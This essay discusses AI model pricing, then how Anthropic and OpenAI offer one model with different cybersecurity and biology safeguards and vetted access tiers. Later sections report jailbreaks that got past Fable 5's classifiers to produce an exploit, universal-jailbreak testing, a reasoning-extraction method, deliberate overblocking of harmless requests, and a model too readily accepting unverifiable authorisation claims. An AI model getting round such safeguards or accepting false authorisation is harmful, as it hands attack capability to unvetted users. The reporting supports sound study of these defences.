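Customers have often suspected developers of quietly weakening a model after its release. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked to. The results showed that the model had changed, but not that OpenAI had meant to make it worse.

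In 2025, Anthropic traced similar complaints to three faults in its systems and stated that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can check whether answers got worse, but they must rely on the company's own account of its intentions.

Claude Fable 5.2 comes closest to the 486SX, since it is Mythos 5.2 with some abilities blocked, but Anthropic doesn't charge more for Mythos. On Google Cloud's price list, the permissive cybersecurity versions of Carbon and Argon have the same standard price as the ordinary versions, but they didn't get the introductory discount. OpenAI charges twice as much for GPT-6 Cyber as for GPT-6 Astra. It might do so to cover extra costs, such as vetting customers, or because security companies will pay more. Of these companies, only OpenAI prices a restricted model in a way that looks like price discrimination.

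### Subscriptions and free use

Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Alex Smolin applied the theory to language models in *The Economics of Large Language Models* (2025). Their seller is a monopolist that offers several versions of a model and pays for every token it processes. Users have many different tasks and differ in how much errors matter to them. The seller can't observe all these differences, but in the model, users with a similar overall value and scale of work choose similar products. The seller can then maximize profit with a menu of two-part tariffs, each with a fixed fee and a price for use. More intensive users pay higher markups.

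This helps explain why developers sell several plans as well as several models. It's less useful for predicting how high prices will be, since real developers have rivals.

Real subscriptions resemble a two-part tariff with some free use included, since subscribers who reach their limit can often buy credits. Two subscribers on the same plan can therefore pay very different amounts per token, and light users help pay for heavy ones. Yotta Labs (2026) noted in October that GPT-6 Astra cost ChatGPT users nothing extra on plans that included it, while API customers paid $10 and $50 per million tokens. OpenAI listed the same prices for customers whose ChatGPT use is metered.

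In October Anthropic and then OpenAI also began giving subscribers on their $100, $200 and $500 monthly plans API credits equal to the plan's price. At Fable 5.2's price, $200 buys 5 million output tokens. A programmer who would have bought those tokens anyway effectively gets the subscription free. But Anthropic's credits expire, and many subscribers never use the API, so the offer costs the companies much less than its face value.

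Google lets developers use some of its models for free but uses what they submit to improve its products, which it doesn't do with paying customers' data. Gemini 4 Hydrogen is available on these terms, but Carbon and Argon are not. Developers with confidential data therefore have a reason to pay even if the free model is good enough for them.

### The cost of a finished task

Prices per token are hard to compare because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. Suppose an agent fixing a bug in a large program reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000 over many requests. At list prices, that many tokens would cost $20 with Claude Fable 5.2, $10 with Opus 5.5, $5 with Sonnet 5.5 and $0.25 with Haiku 5.5. The Haiku figure assumes that every prompt stays within 100,000 tokens, and it would rise to $1.25 if every prompt were longer.

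Agents often reread the same text at each step, and caching that text lowers the actual bill. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens for new text sent to Fable 5.2, but $0.20 for text the model reads from its cache. If 90% of the input came from the cache, the Fable job would cost about $6, not counting the charge for storing the text.

Models also differ in how often they succeed. Anthropic publishes success rates for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. In the example, an attempt costs $20 with Fable and $10 with Opus. The table shows the expected cost of one success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the model's success rate.

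| Test | Fable 5.2 success rate | Opus 5.5 success rate | Cost per success, Fable | Cost per success, Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1% | 45.5% | $40.73 | $21.98 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 42.5% | $38.91 | $23.53 |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 41.3% | 21.3% | $48.43 | $46.95 |

At twice the price per attempt, Fable costs less per successful attempt than Opus 5.5 only where it succeeds more than twice as often. It comes close to that on the freelance projects but not on the other two tests, which fits Anthropic's advice to start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday work.

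The calculation is biased toward the cheaper model in two ways, though. It assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. It also leaves out the cost of checking the result. On AutomationBench, Fable becomes cheaper per success once checking an attempt costs more than about $38, which an expert can easily charge for an hour's work.

Artificial Analysis avoids guessing at token counts by publishing what it spends to run its full set of tests on each model. In October, Willison reported that three models that had all scored 53 cost $2,407 (Gemini 4 Argon), $5,324 (GPT-6 Astra) and $13,129 (Claude Fable 5.1) to test. Astra and Fable had the same list price, so the difference came mostly from how many tokens they used and how much of their input came from a cache. Within Anthropic's family, Fable 5.1 cost five times as much per token as Sonnet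 5.5 but only 1.8 times as much to test. A customer comparing list prices would have greatly overestimated how much Sonnet saved.

The size of a token can also change between models. According to eesel AI, Anthropic says that Claude models from version 4.7 onwards split the same text into about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 per million input tokens and Sonnet 5 cost $2, a cut of a third. If Sonnet 5 split text into 30% more tokens, the cost of reading the same document fell by only about 13%.

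### Effort settings and routing

A customer can spend more by choosing a larger model or by letting a smaller one work for longer. OpenAI recommends starting GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort and raising the effort level if the improvement "is worth the added time and tokens."

The three cheapest models in the first table show how much this setting matters. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored about 19 at low effort, for about 4 cents a task, and 34.5 at its second-highest setting, for 25 cents. GPT-6 Luna scored about 9.5 without reasoning, for 7 cents, and 23.5 with it, for only 10 cents. Muse Ember has the same list price as Haiku for short prompts, but it scored 36 for 14 cents, slightly above Haiku's 34.5 for little more than half the cost.

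Price tiers can therefore overlap. When Willison had models draw a pelican on a bicycle, the drawing cost 13.7 cents from GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort but 11.6 cents from GPT-6.2 Astra at high effort, although Astra costs four times as much per token. These are single drawings, so they don't show how much the tiers overlap.

The software around a model also affects the cost of using it. Willison reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles in unfamiliar game-like environments, for $26,000 with the standard test software. With an adapter that kept the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. OpenAI has trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries, and advertises its cost per task as well as its price per token.

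Many customers now use several models and choose one for each piece of work, a practice known as routing. The writer Drew Breunig, whom Willison quotes, thought Fable had given people a reason to do this. Earlier models had kept improving at the same price or less, so there was little point in carefully choosing which model did what. Fable cost much more, and the cheaper models were good enough for much of the work, so his team began dividing its work between models.

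A simple form of routing is to try a cheap model first and pass its failures to an expensive one. Suppose a company has 100 repair jobs like the one in the example. Using Fable for all of them would cost $2,000. If Sonnet tries them first, at $5 each, and completes 70, Fable is needed only for the remaining 30, and the total falls to $1,100. This saves money whenever the cheap model's success rate is higher than its price as a share of the expensive model's price. That share is 25% for Sonnet and Fable, and only about 1% for Haiku and Fable.

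The saving depends on telling good answers from bad ones cheaply. Automatic tests can check much software, but checking a legal opinion may take an hour of a lawyer's time. In *FrugalGPT* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou trained a small model to judge each answer and decide whether to ask a more expensive model. On benchmarks with answers that are easy to mark, the system matched the best single model at up to 98% lower cost.

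Developers also design the models in a family to be used together. Google recommends Carbon and Argon for designing systems and finding subtle bugs, and Hydrogen for writing code and running tests under their direction. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as a lead agent that can coordinate more than a thousand subagents. Sales of the expensive model can then increase sales of the cheap one. The example of A and B doesn't allow for this because each of them buys only one model.

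### Falling prices

Anthropic's prices have fallen within each class of model, though not steadily. Opus 4.1 cost $15 and $75 per million input and output tokens, Opus 4.5 cost $5 and $25, and Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. The price of Haiku, the small model, rose from $0.80 and $4 for version 3.5 to $1 and $5 for version 4.5, then fell by 90%. Meanwhile, Anthropic added Fable above Opus at $10 and $50, so the price of its most expensive class fell and then rose again.

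The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen much faster. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold fall. A rate of 13-fold a year would give only about 47-fold over 18 months, so the pace varies a lot with the test and the score. Benchmark scores can overstate progress on ordinary work if developers have trained their models on similar questions.

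GPT-6.2 Sol came out in November 2026, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis found that Sol matched Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Sol's list price is 20% of Astra's, which accounts for most of the saving. The rest could come from using fewer tokens or from cached input, which costs a tenth as much with Sol.

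Meta's cheapest model, Muse Ember, cannot yet fully replace the larger Muse Wonder. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Artificial Analysis put Ember's cost per task at about a fiftieth of Wonder's, but Ember scored 36 to Wonder's 44. Customers still have to pay for Wonder if their work needs the extra ability, but otherwise they can save about 98%.

A model with a lower price per token can still cost more to use. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra. At high effort, the cost of generating Willison's pelican fell from 18 cents to 12, but at maximum effort it rose from 63 cents to 89 because the newer model used far more tokens.

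Falling prices also make it expensive to delay a release. Eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, OpenAI offered the same benchmark score at a fifth of the price per token. A developer that withholds a finished model for three months may therefore miss most of the period when customers would have paid a premium for it, although it can still use the model to train cheaper ones.

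## How one model is offered with different safeguards

A developer that keeps a finished model off the market loses sales. Anthropic avoided much of that loss on 9 June 2026 by releasing one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which differed only in their safeguards. Fable 5 was available to anyone, and Mythos 5 only to approved users. Both cost $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output. The earlier Claude Mythos Preview had cost more than twice as much.

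### Three requests to the same model

The invented library website shows how the split works. It has a flaw that lets a logged-in reader open someone else's account by changing the card number in the web address.

Suppose the programmer who maintains the site asks Fable 5 to make the account page load faster. On Anthropic's servers, classifiers, which are separate AI systems smaller than the main model, check the request and the answer for signs of misuse. They find nothing related to hacking, so the programmer gets Fable's answer. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos.

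The programmer then asks for the ten-line program that would prove the flaw is real. That program is an exploit, so the cybersecurity classifier should flag the request and stop Fable from answering. The request then goes to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model Anthropic had at the time, and the programmer sees a notice about the switch. Opus has its own safeguards, so it may also decline. API customers have to configure this fallback themselves.

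Now suppose the library hires a security company that belongs to Project Glasswing, and the company's tester sends the same request to Mythos 5. Anthropic has lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for the company, so the model writes the program. Anthropic has approved the company but not this particular test, and it relies on the company to have the library's permission.

Anthropic lifts safeguards separately for each subject. It planned to give some biologists the same model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

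A fallback to Opus withholds only the capabilities that Fable has and Opus lacks. Opus 4.8 can easily write ten lines of code, so the safeguard would hardly slow down a thief who wanted the library's data. In June, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested older and cheaper models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could write the same exploit. The safeguards matter more for flaws that only a very capable model can find or exploit.

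### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

A classifier can block a harmless request, which is a false positive, or miss a harmful one. Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Suppose a classifier gives each request a score for how dangerous it looks and blocks every request above a cut-off. Out of 100,000 requests about security, 100 are harmful. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

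| Cut-off | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 500 |
| Low | 98 | 2 | 10,000 |

The low cut-off blocks 18 more harmful requests than a higher one, and 9,500 more harmless ones. About 99% of the requests the low cut-off blocks are harmless, even though the classifier classifies most requests correctly.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, and calls these a "safety margin". It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, said it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

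The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier may only get answers to requests that were harmless anyway. Anthropic considered Amazon's finding a jailbreak of this kind, but the US government took it seriously enough to impose the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend both models. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

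### How well the safeguards held up

Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* gives the scores from Anthropic's launch chart. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts on a test involving vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and scored 83.8% on CyberGym, another security test. Fable 5 scored zero on both. Anthropic had turned off the fallback to Opus, so Opus's answers didn't count towards Fable's scores, and nobody tried to evade the classifiers. The zeros show that the classifiers recognised undisguised requests, but a classifier that blocked everything to do with security would have produced the same scores.

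Other tests did include attempts to evade the safeguards. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable complied with none, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. In an external bug bounty, which pays people for the weaknesses they find, participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour rather than a single behaviour. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a short first round of testing.

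If every hour of testing had the same small chance of success, testers who had no successes in 1,000 hours still couldn't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a rate as high as one success about every 330 hours. Ten people working full-time would reach 330 hours in less than a week, which a criminal group or a government could easily afford.

Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. The test results are reasonable evidence that jailbreaks take a lot of effort, but they don't show how quickly Anthropic would notice one.

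On 30 June Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. For Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, two outside organisations tested the cybersecurity safeguards, and the company Gray Swan ran automated tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. That may be a weaker claim than finding no universal jailbreak, because severity on Anthropic's draft scale also depends on how hard a jailbreak is to discover and use. A universal jailbreak that took great skill might not count as critical.

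### Who pays for false positives

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A particular customer can infer little from that average about their own sessions. For example, if security staff account for 40 of 1,000 sessions, and the classifiers interrupt 30 of those and 10 of the other 960, the average is 4%, but the rate is 75% for security staff and about 1% for everyone else.

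Early reports suggested that false positives affected defenders heavily. According to longform.social, Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, told the magazine CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Lee was describing his first tests, and no one has published a broader measurement of the problem among security staff.

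The interruptions also lose Anthropic business. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Some of the reduction came from more precise classifiers, and some came from letting Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities. It still wasn't allowed to write exploits for them, so the library's programmer could ask it to find the missing check but not to write the program that proves it. Anthropic also continued to send two kinds of requests to Opus: penetration testing (attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses) and finding flaws in compiled programs without their source code.

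Because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, the difference between their scores roughly measures how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. A customer whose work resembled that test would have lost about one success in twelve by using Fable. The difference was smaller for version 5.2 on a test of scientific work, where Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable scored 74.6%.

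### The biology filter

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked, while earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set related to biological weapons. Anthropic no longer trusted the narrower approach because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and its models had become better at real laboratory tasks.

One of its tests involved adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic hadn't trained for the task, outperformed AI systems built specifically for work on proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

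Useful and harmful biology are often hard to separate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it after isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A request to study such a toxin could come from a drug company or from someone who wants to poison people.

The company says waiting for a better filter would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. Biologists therefore got a worse product so that programmers and other customers could have Fable sooner.

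Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it. In August it announced that biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its tests. People could now ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and textbook biology, but Fable still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. It published no figure for how much the classifier missed, so readers can see how much more useful the model became but can't tell whether it also became less safe.

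Biology requests that trigger a fallback now go to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Cybersecurity requests that trigger one still go to Opus 4.8, even in Fable 5.2, although Anthropic has since released two stronger Opus models. A likely reason is that the newer models are too good at hacking to be a safe substitute. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 81.3% on a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, compared with 89.6% for Mythos 5.2.

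### The distillation filter

Another classifier looks for customers who collect Fable's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to do this for developers in authoritarian countries. Anthropic treats this as a safety risk as well as a commercial one, because the new model could have much of Fable's ability and none of its safeguards. At launch, Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answered suspicious requests, so a competitor would learn from it instead of Fable.

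Anthropic has an obvious business interest in this filter, but not in blocking exploits. That interest doesn't make the safety argument wrong, because safeguards on Fable would achieve little if someone could soon download a model that copied its abilities but had no safeguards.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also blocked a publicly documented way of extracting the model's reasoning. The change applied first to new API accounts and will apply to everyone with future models. A small number of customers will have to change their software.

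At launch, Anthropic also had a less visible safeguard, aimed at work on developing AI. According to the company's description, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would make Fable less effective, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, without telling the user or switching to another model. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced such silent interventions.

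A silent safeguard gives a competitor less information about what triggers it. But a customer whose work it degrades by mistake can't report the problem, because they see only poor output. A visible fallback at least lets the customer switch models or complain.

### Keeping records for 30 days

A check on one request can miss an attack that someone spreads over many requests. Anthropic therefore began to keep all prompts to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models' answers, for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' cloud services. The records also help it find harmless requests that its checks flagged by mistake. Anthropic said it would use the data only for safety, log every time a person looked at it, and delete it after 30 days "in almost all cases".

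Many businesses had used Claude with zero data retention, meaning Anthropic didn't store their requests. A hospital or bank may have promised its customers that no outside company would keep their data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" were now "adjacent concepts".

Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement in September after businesses complained that they couldn't use its best models with sensitive information, Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the data on cloud servers that the customer controls, where Anthropic's automated systems check it. By default, the customer does any human review. This should work well against an employee who misuses an account or an outsider who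 steals one. It offers less protection if the customer is dishonest, since the customer would be reviewing its own conduct.

The new system was still not generally available in early December. Until it is, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero data retention, while Anthropic keeps everyone else's data for 30 days by default. For customers with zero retention, Anthropic is for now forgoing the records it introduced to catch attacks spread over many requests.

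### Applying for Mythos

In June, only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5. Security workers can now apply for access through a three-level programme, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Each level covers Mythos 5.2 and recent Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
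| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Mythos, once a single product with its cybersecurity safeguards off, therefore now comes with safeguards that vary by access level. A tester with Defense Access might still be blocked when asking for the library exploit. That level covers confirming that a vulnerability is real, but developing an exploit requires the next level, and a ten-line program that confirms the vulnerability is also an exploit. Anthropic warns that its classifiers still sometimes block permitted work at every level.

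Individuals must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number, and provide more evidence for the higher levels. All applicants must describe their security work. A separate programme covers the life sciences, and approval in one field does not change the safeguards in the other.

### OpenAI's route to Daybreak

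OpenAI had begun to loosen safeguards for approved users four months before Fable 5 came out. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used classifiers to look for suspicious activity. The company admitted that earlier restrictions had hindered legitimate work, because defenders and attackers can make the same requests. Under the pilot, users who verified their identity would face fewer restrictions.

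On 14 April OpenAI added more levels and a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it made by fine-tuning GPT-5.4 (training it further for a particular purpose). GPT-5.4-Cyber refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled software without the source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI planned to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, though only selected security companies, organisations and researchers would get the new model at first. OpenAI also gave the model to the US and UK government testing bodies.

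Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted this with Anthropic, which was letting only about 40 organisations use Mythos Preview. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April and also offered it through the programme. On 7 May it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

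The programme is now called Daybreak and has Blue and Red levels. The table is based on OpenAI's current help page. "Reduced" means the model refuses fewer security requests when the user switches Daybreak on.

| Model | No Daybreak approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Standard, or reduced if the organisation also has Red | Reduced |
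| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard | Standard | Reduced |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, for existing approved users only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, with separate approval |

Blue has become less useful with each new group of models. It loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but does nothing for GPT-6.2 Sol. Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI says some may have it as an exception. An independent researcher can therefore normally get fewer refusals only on models that OpenAI has since replaced. The same researcher can apply to Anthropic for defensive use of Mythos 5.2, so the contrast that Axios drew in April has partly reversed.

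OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, their security skills, the work they plan to do and the account they will use. Individuals must be at least 18. In April the company promised "clear, objective criteria", but it now also considers whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which is harder to judge objectively than someone's identity.

An organisation with Red approval automatically qualifies for GPT-5.6 Cyber but has to apply separately for GPT-6 Cyber and pass a check of its security setup. Approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, which OpenAI decides on separately. A GPT-6 Cyber customer that uses zero data retention through the API must also set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

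### Stolen accounts

Stealing an ordinary Fable account gives hackers no extra permissions, because everyone gets the same safeguards, but an approved Mythos or Daybreak account is much more valuable to them. There can be far more of these targets than approved organisations, since 40 organisations that each filled 75 red-team seats would have 3,000 users in total.

Anthropic requires participants to use multi-factor authentication, in which a password alone isn't enough to log in, and to replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a secret code that lets software use an account, so a stolen one would work for a week at most. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys and will require a login method that resists fake login pages. Organisations at the higher levels must also run background checks on staff and control the devices their staff use.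 Anthropic relies on organisations' own declarations for much of this, though its API console keeps access off until certain settings are correct.

OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default. An administrator has to enable it for particular people or projects, and users must then turn it on for a request. This mostly prevents accidental use, since a thief who controls an enabled account could turn it on too. GPT-6 Cyber has a stronger barrier because API requests must come from internet addresses the customer has listed in advance, so a stolen key won't work from anywhere else.

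Developers can't rely on the model to detect that an approved account has changed hands. Anthropic's system card for the 5.1 models reports that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. This makes account checks more important.

### When the classifiers fail

Because Fable has all of Mythos's abilities, a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity could give an attacker much of what Anthropic reserves for approved security teams. Training the model to refuse and monitoring its use provide some backup, but much of the protection depends on the classifiers.

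OpenAI's Cyber models are separate from its general ones, so someone who got past the safeguards on GPT-5.4 wouldn't have gained the abilities that extra training gave GPT-5.4-Cyber. But the separation protects only those added abilities. OpenAI also reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra for Red customers, so its general models have abilities that it doesn't want everyone to use freely. To restrict those, OpenAI too depends on safeguards.

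A separate model for approved users needs its own training and may need its own chips, which a small group may not fully use. It can also fall behind the developer's other models. GPT-6 Cyber belongs to an older generation than GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas Anthropic can update Fable and Mythos on the same day.

In August Anthropic introduced a way to use Mythos that doesn't require approving each user for direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting people prompt the model directly. Claude Security, a product for business customers, instead runs Mythos in the background to scan a customer's code. It reports each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix, which a person must approve. Anthropic is also working with security companies that want to build Mythos into their products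 this way.

A customer of such a product can't ask Mythos for an exploit, so a classifier has less to catch and a stolen account is less useful to a thief. The customer also loses flexibility. Claude Security could find the library's missing check and suggest a patch, but the customer would need another way to get the ten-line program that confirms the patch works.

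## The decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

Two months before Anthropic released one model under the names Fable and Mythos, it withheld an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour check of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never before run such a check ahead of wide internal use. Further testing showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners because of this finding.

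Some of this became public early because Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft's warning of coming models that exploit vulnerabilities "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said it didn't plan to release it generally. It was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without putting the model on general sale.

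### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its programme for the partners Project Glasswing. Eleven organisations joined at launch: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, so they could scan their own code and open-source code.

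*Project Glasswing* (2026) says that Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which vulnerabilities the participants had fixed.

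Participants could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's classifiers were set to detect three kinds of activity: work that is almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; work that has some legitimate uses but could do serious harm, such as developing exploits; and work that is usually legitimate, such as looking for vulnerabilities. They did not block any of this activity, so that the partners' security teams could work freely. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its choice of partners to prevent misuse. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls the arrangement a "differential access program".

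### What the tests measured

Most of the launch evidence came from Anthropic. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own trials and described them in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added results from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two new benchmarks led by university researchers.

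| Test | Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes in 250 attempts |
| OSS-Fuzz | Crash about 1,000 open-source projects, with one run at each of some 7,000 entry points | No full takeovers of a program | 10 full takeovers |
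| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities from a description, with one try each | 67% | 83% |
| The Last Ones | Carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 16 steps on average | 22 steps on average |
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome | Ran its own code in none | Ran its own code in 21 |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 898 known vulnerabilities, with two hours for each | 15 successes | 157 successes |

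The Firefox test, which measured how well the models exploit flaws, shows the largest difference. Opus 4.6 had already found these flaws in an earlier project with Mozilla, the browser's maker, which had since fixed them. Anthropic sorted the crashes they caused into 50 groups and gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each. It left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits what a compromised web page can reach, so a successful exploit would not by itself have taken over someone's computer. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic reran the test without those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

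The two models were closer on CyberGym, partly because there was little room left for improvement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that about 5% of the tasks have descriptions too vague to solve, and used a later score of 74% for Opus 4.6. On another benchmark, Cybench, Mythos Preview solved every challenge Anthropic gave it, so the test could no longer measure further progress.

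The AI Security Institute estimated that its simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, but it failed to finish a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system. A newer version of the model later completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Nobody was defending either network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The Institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

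Anthropic also searched for flaws that nobody had reported. Its best-known find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and got several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

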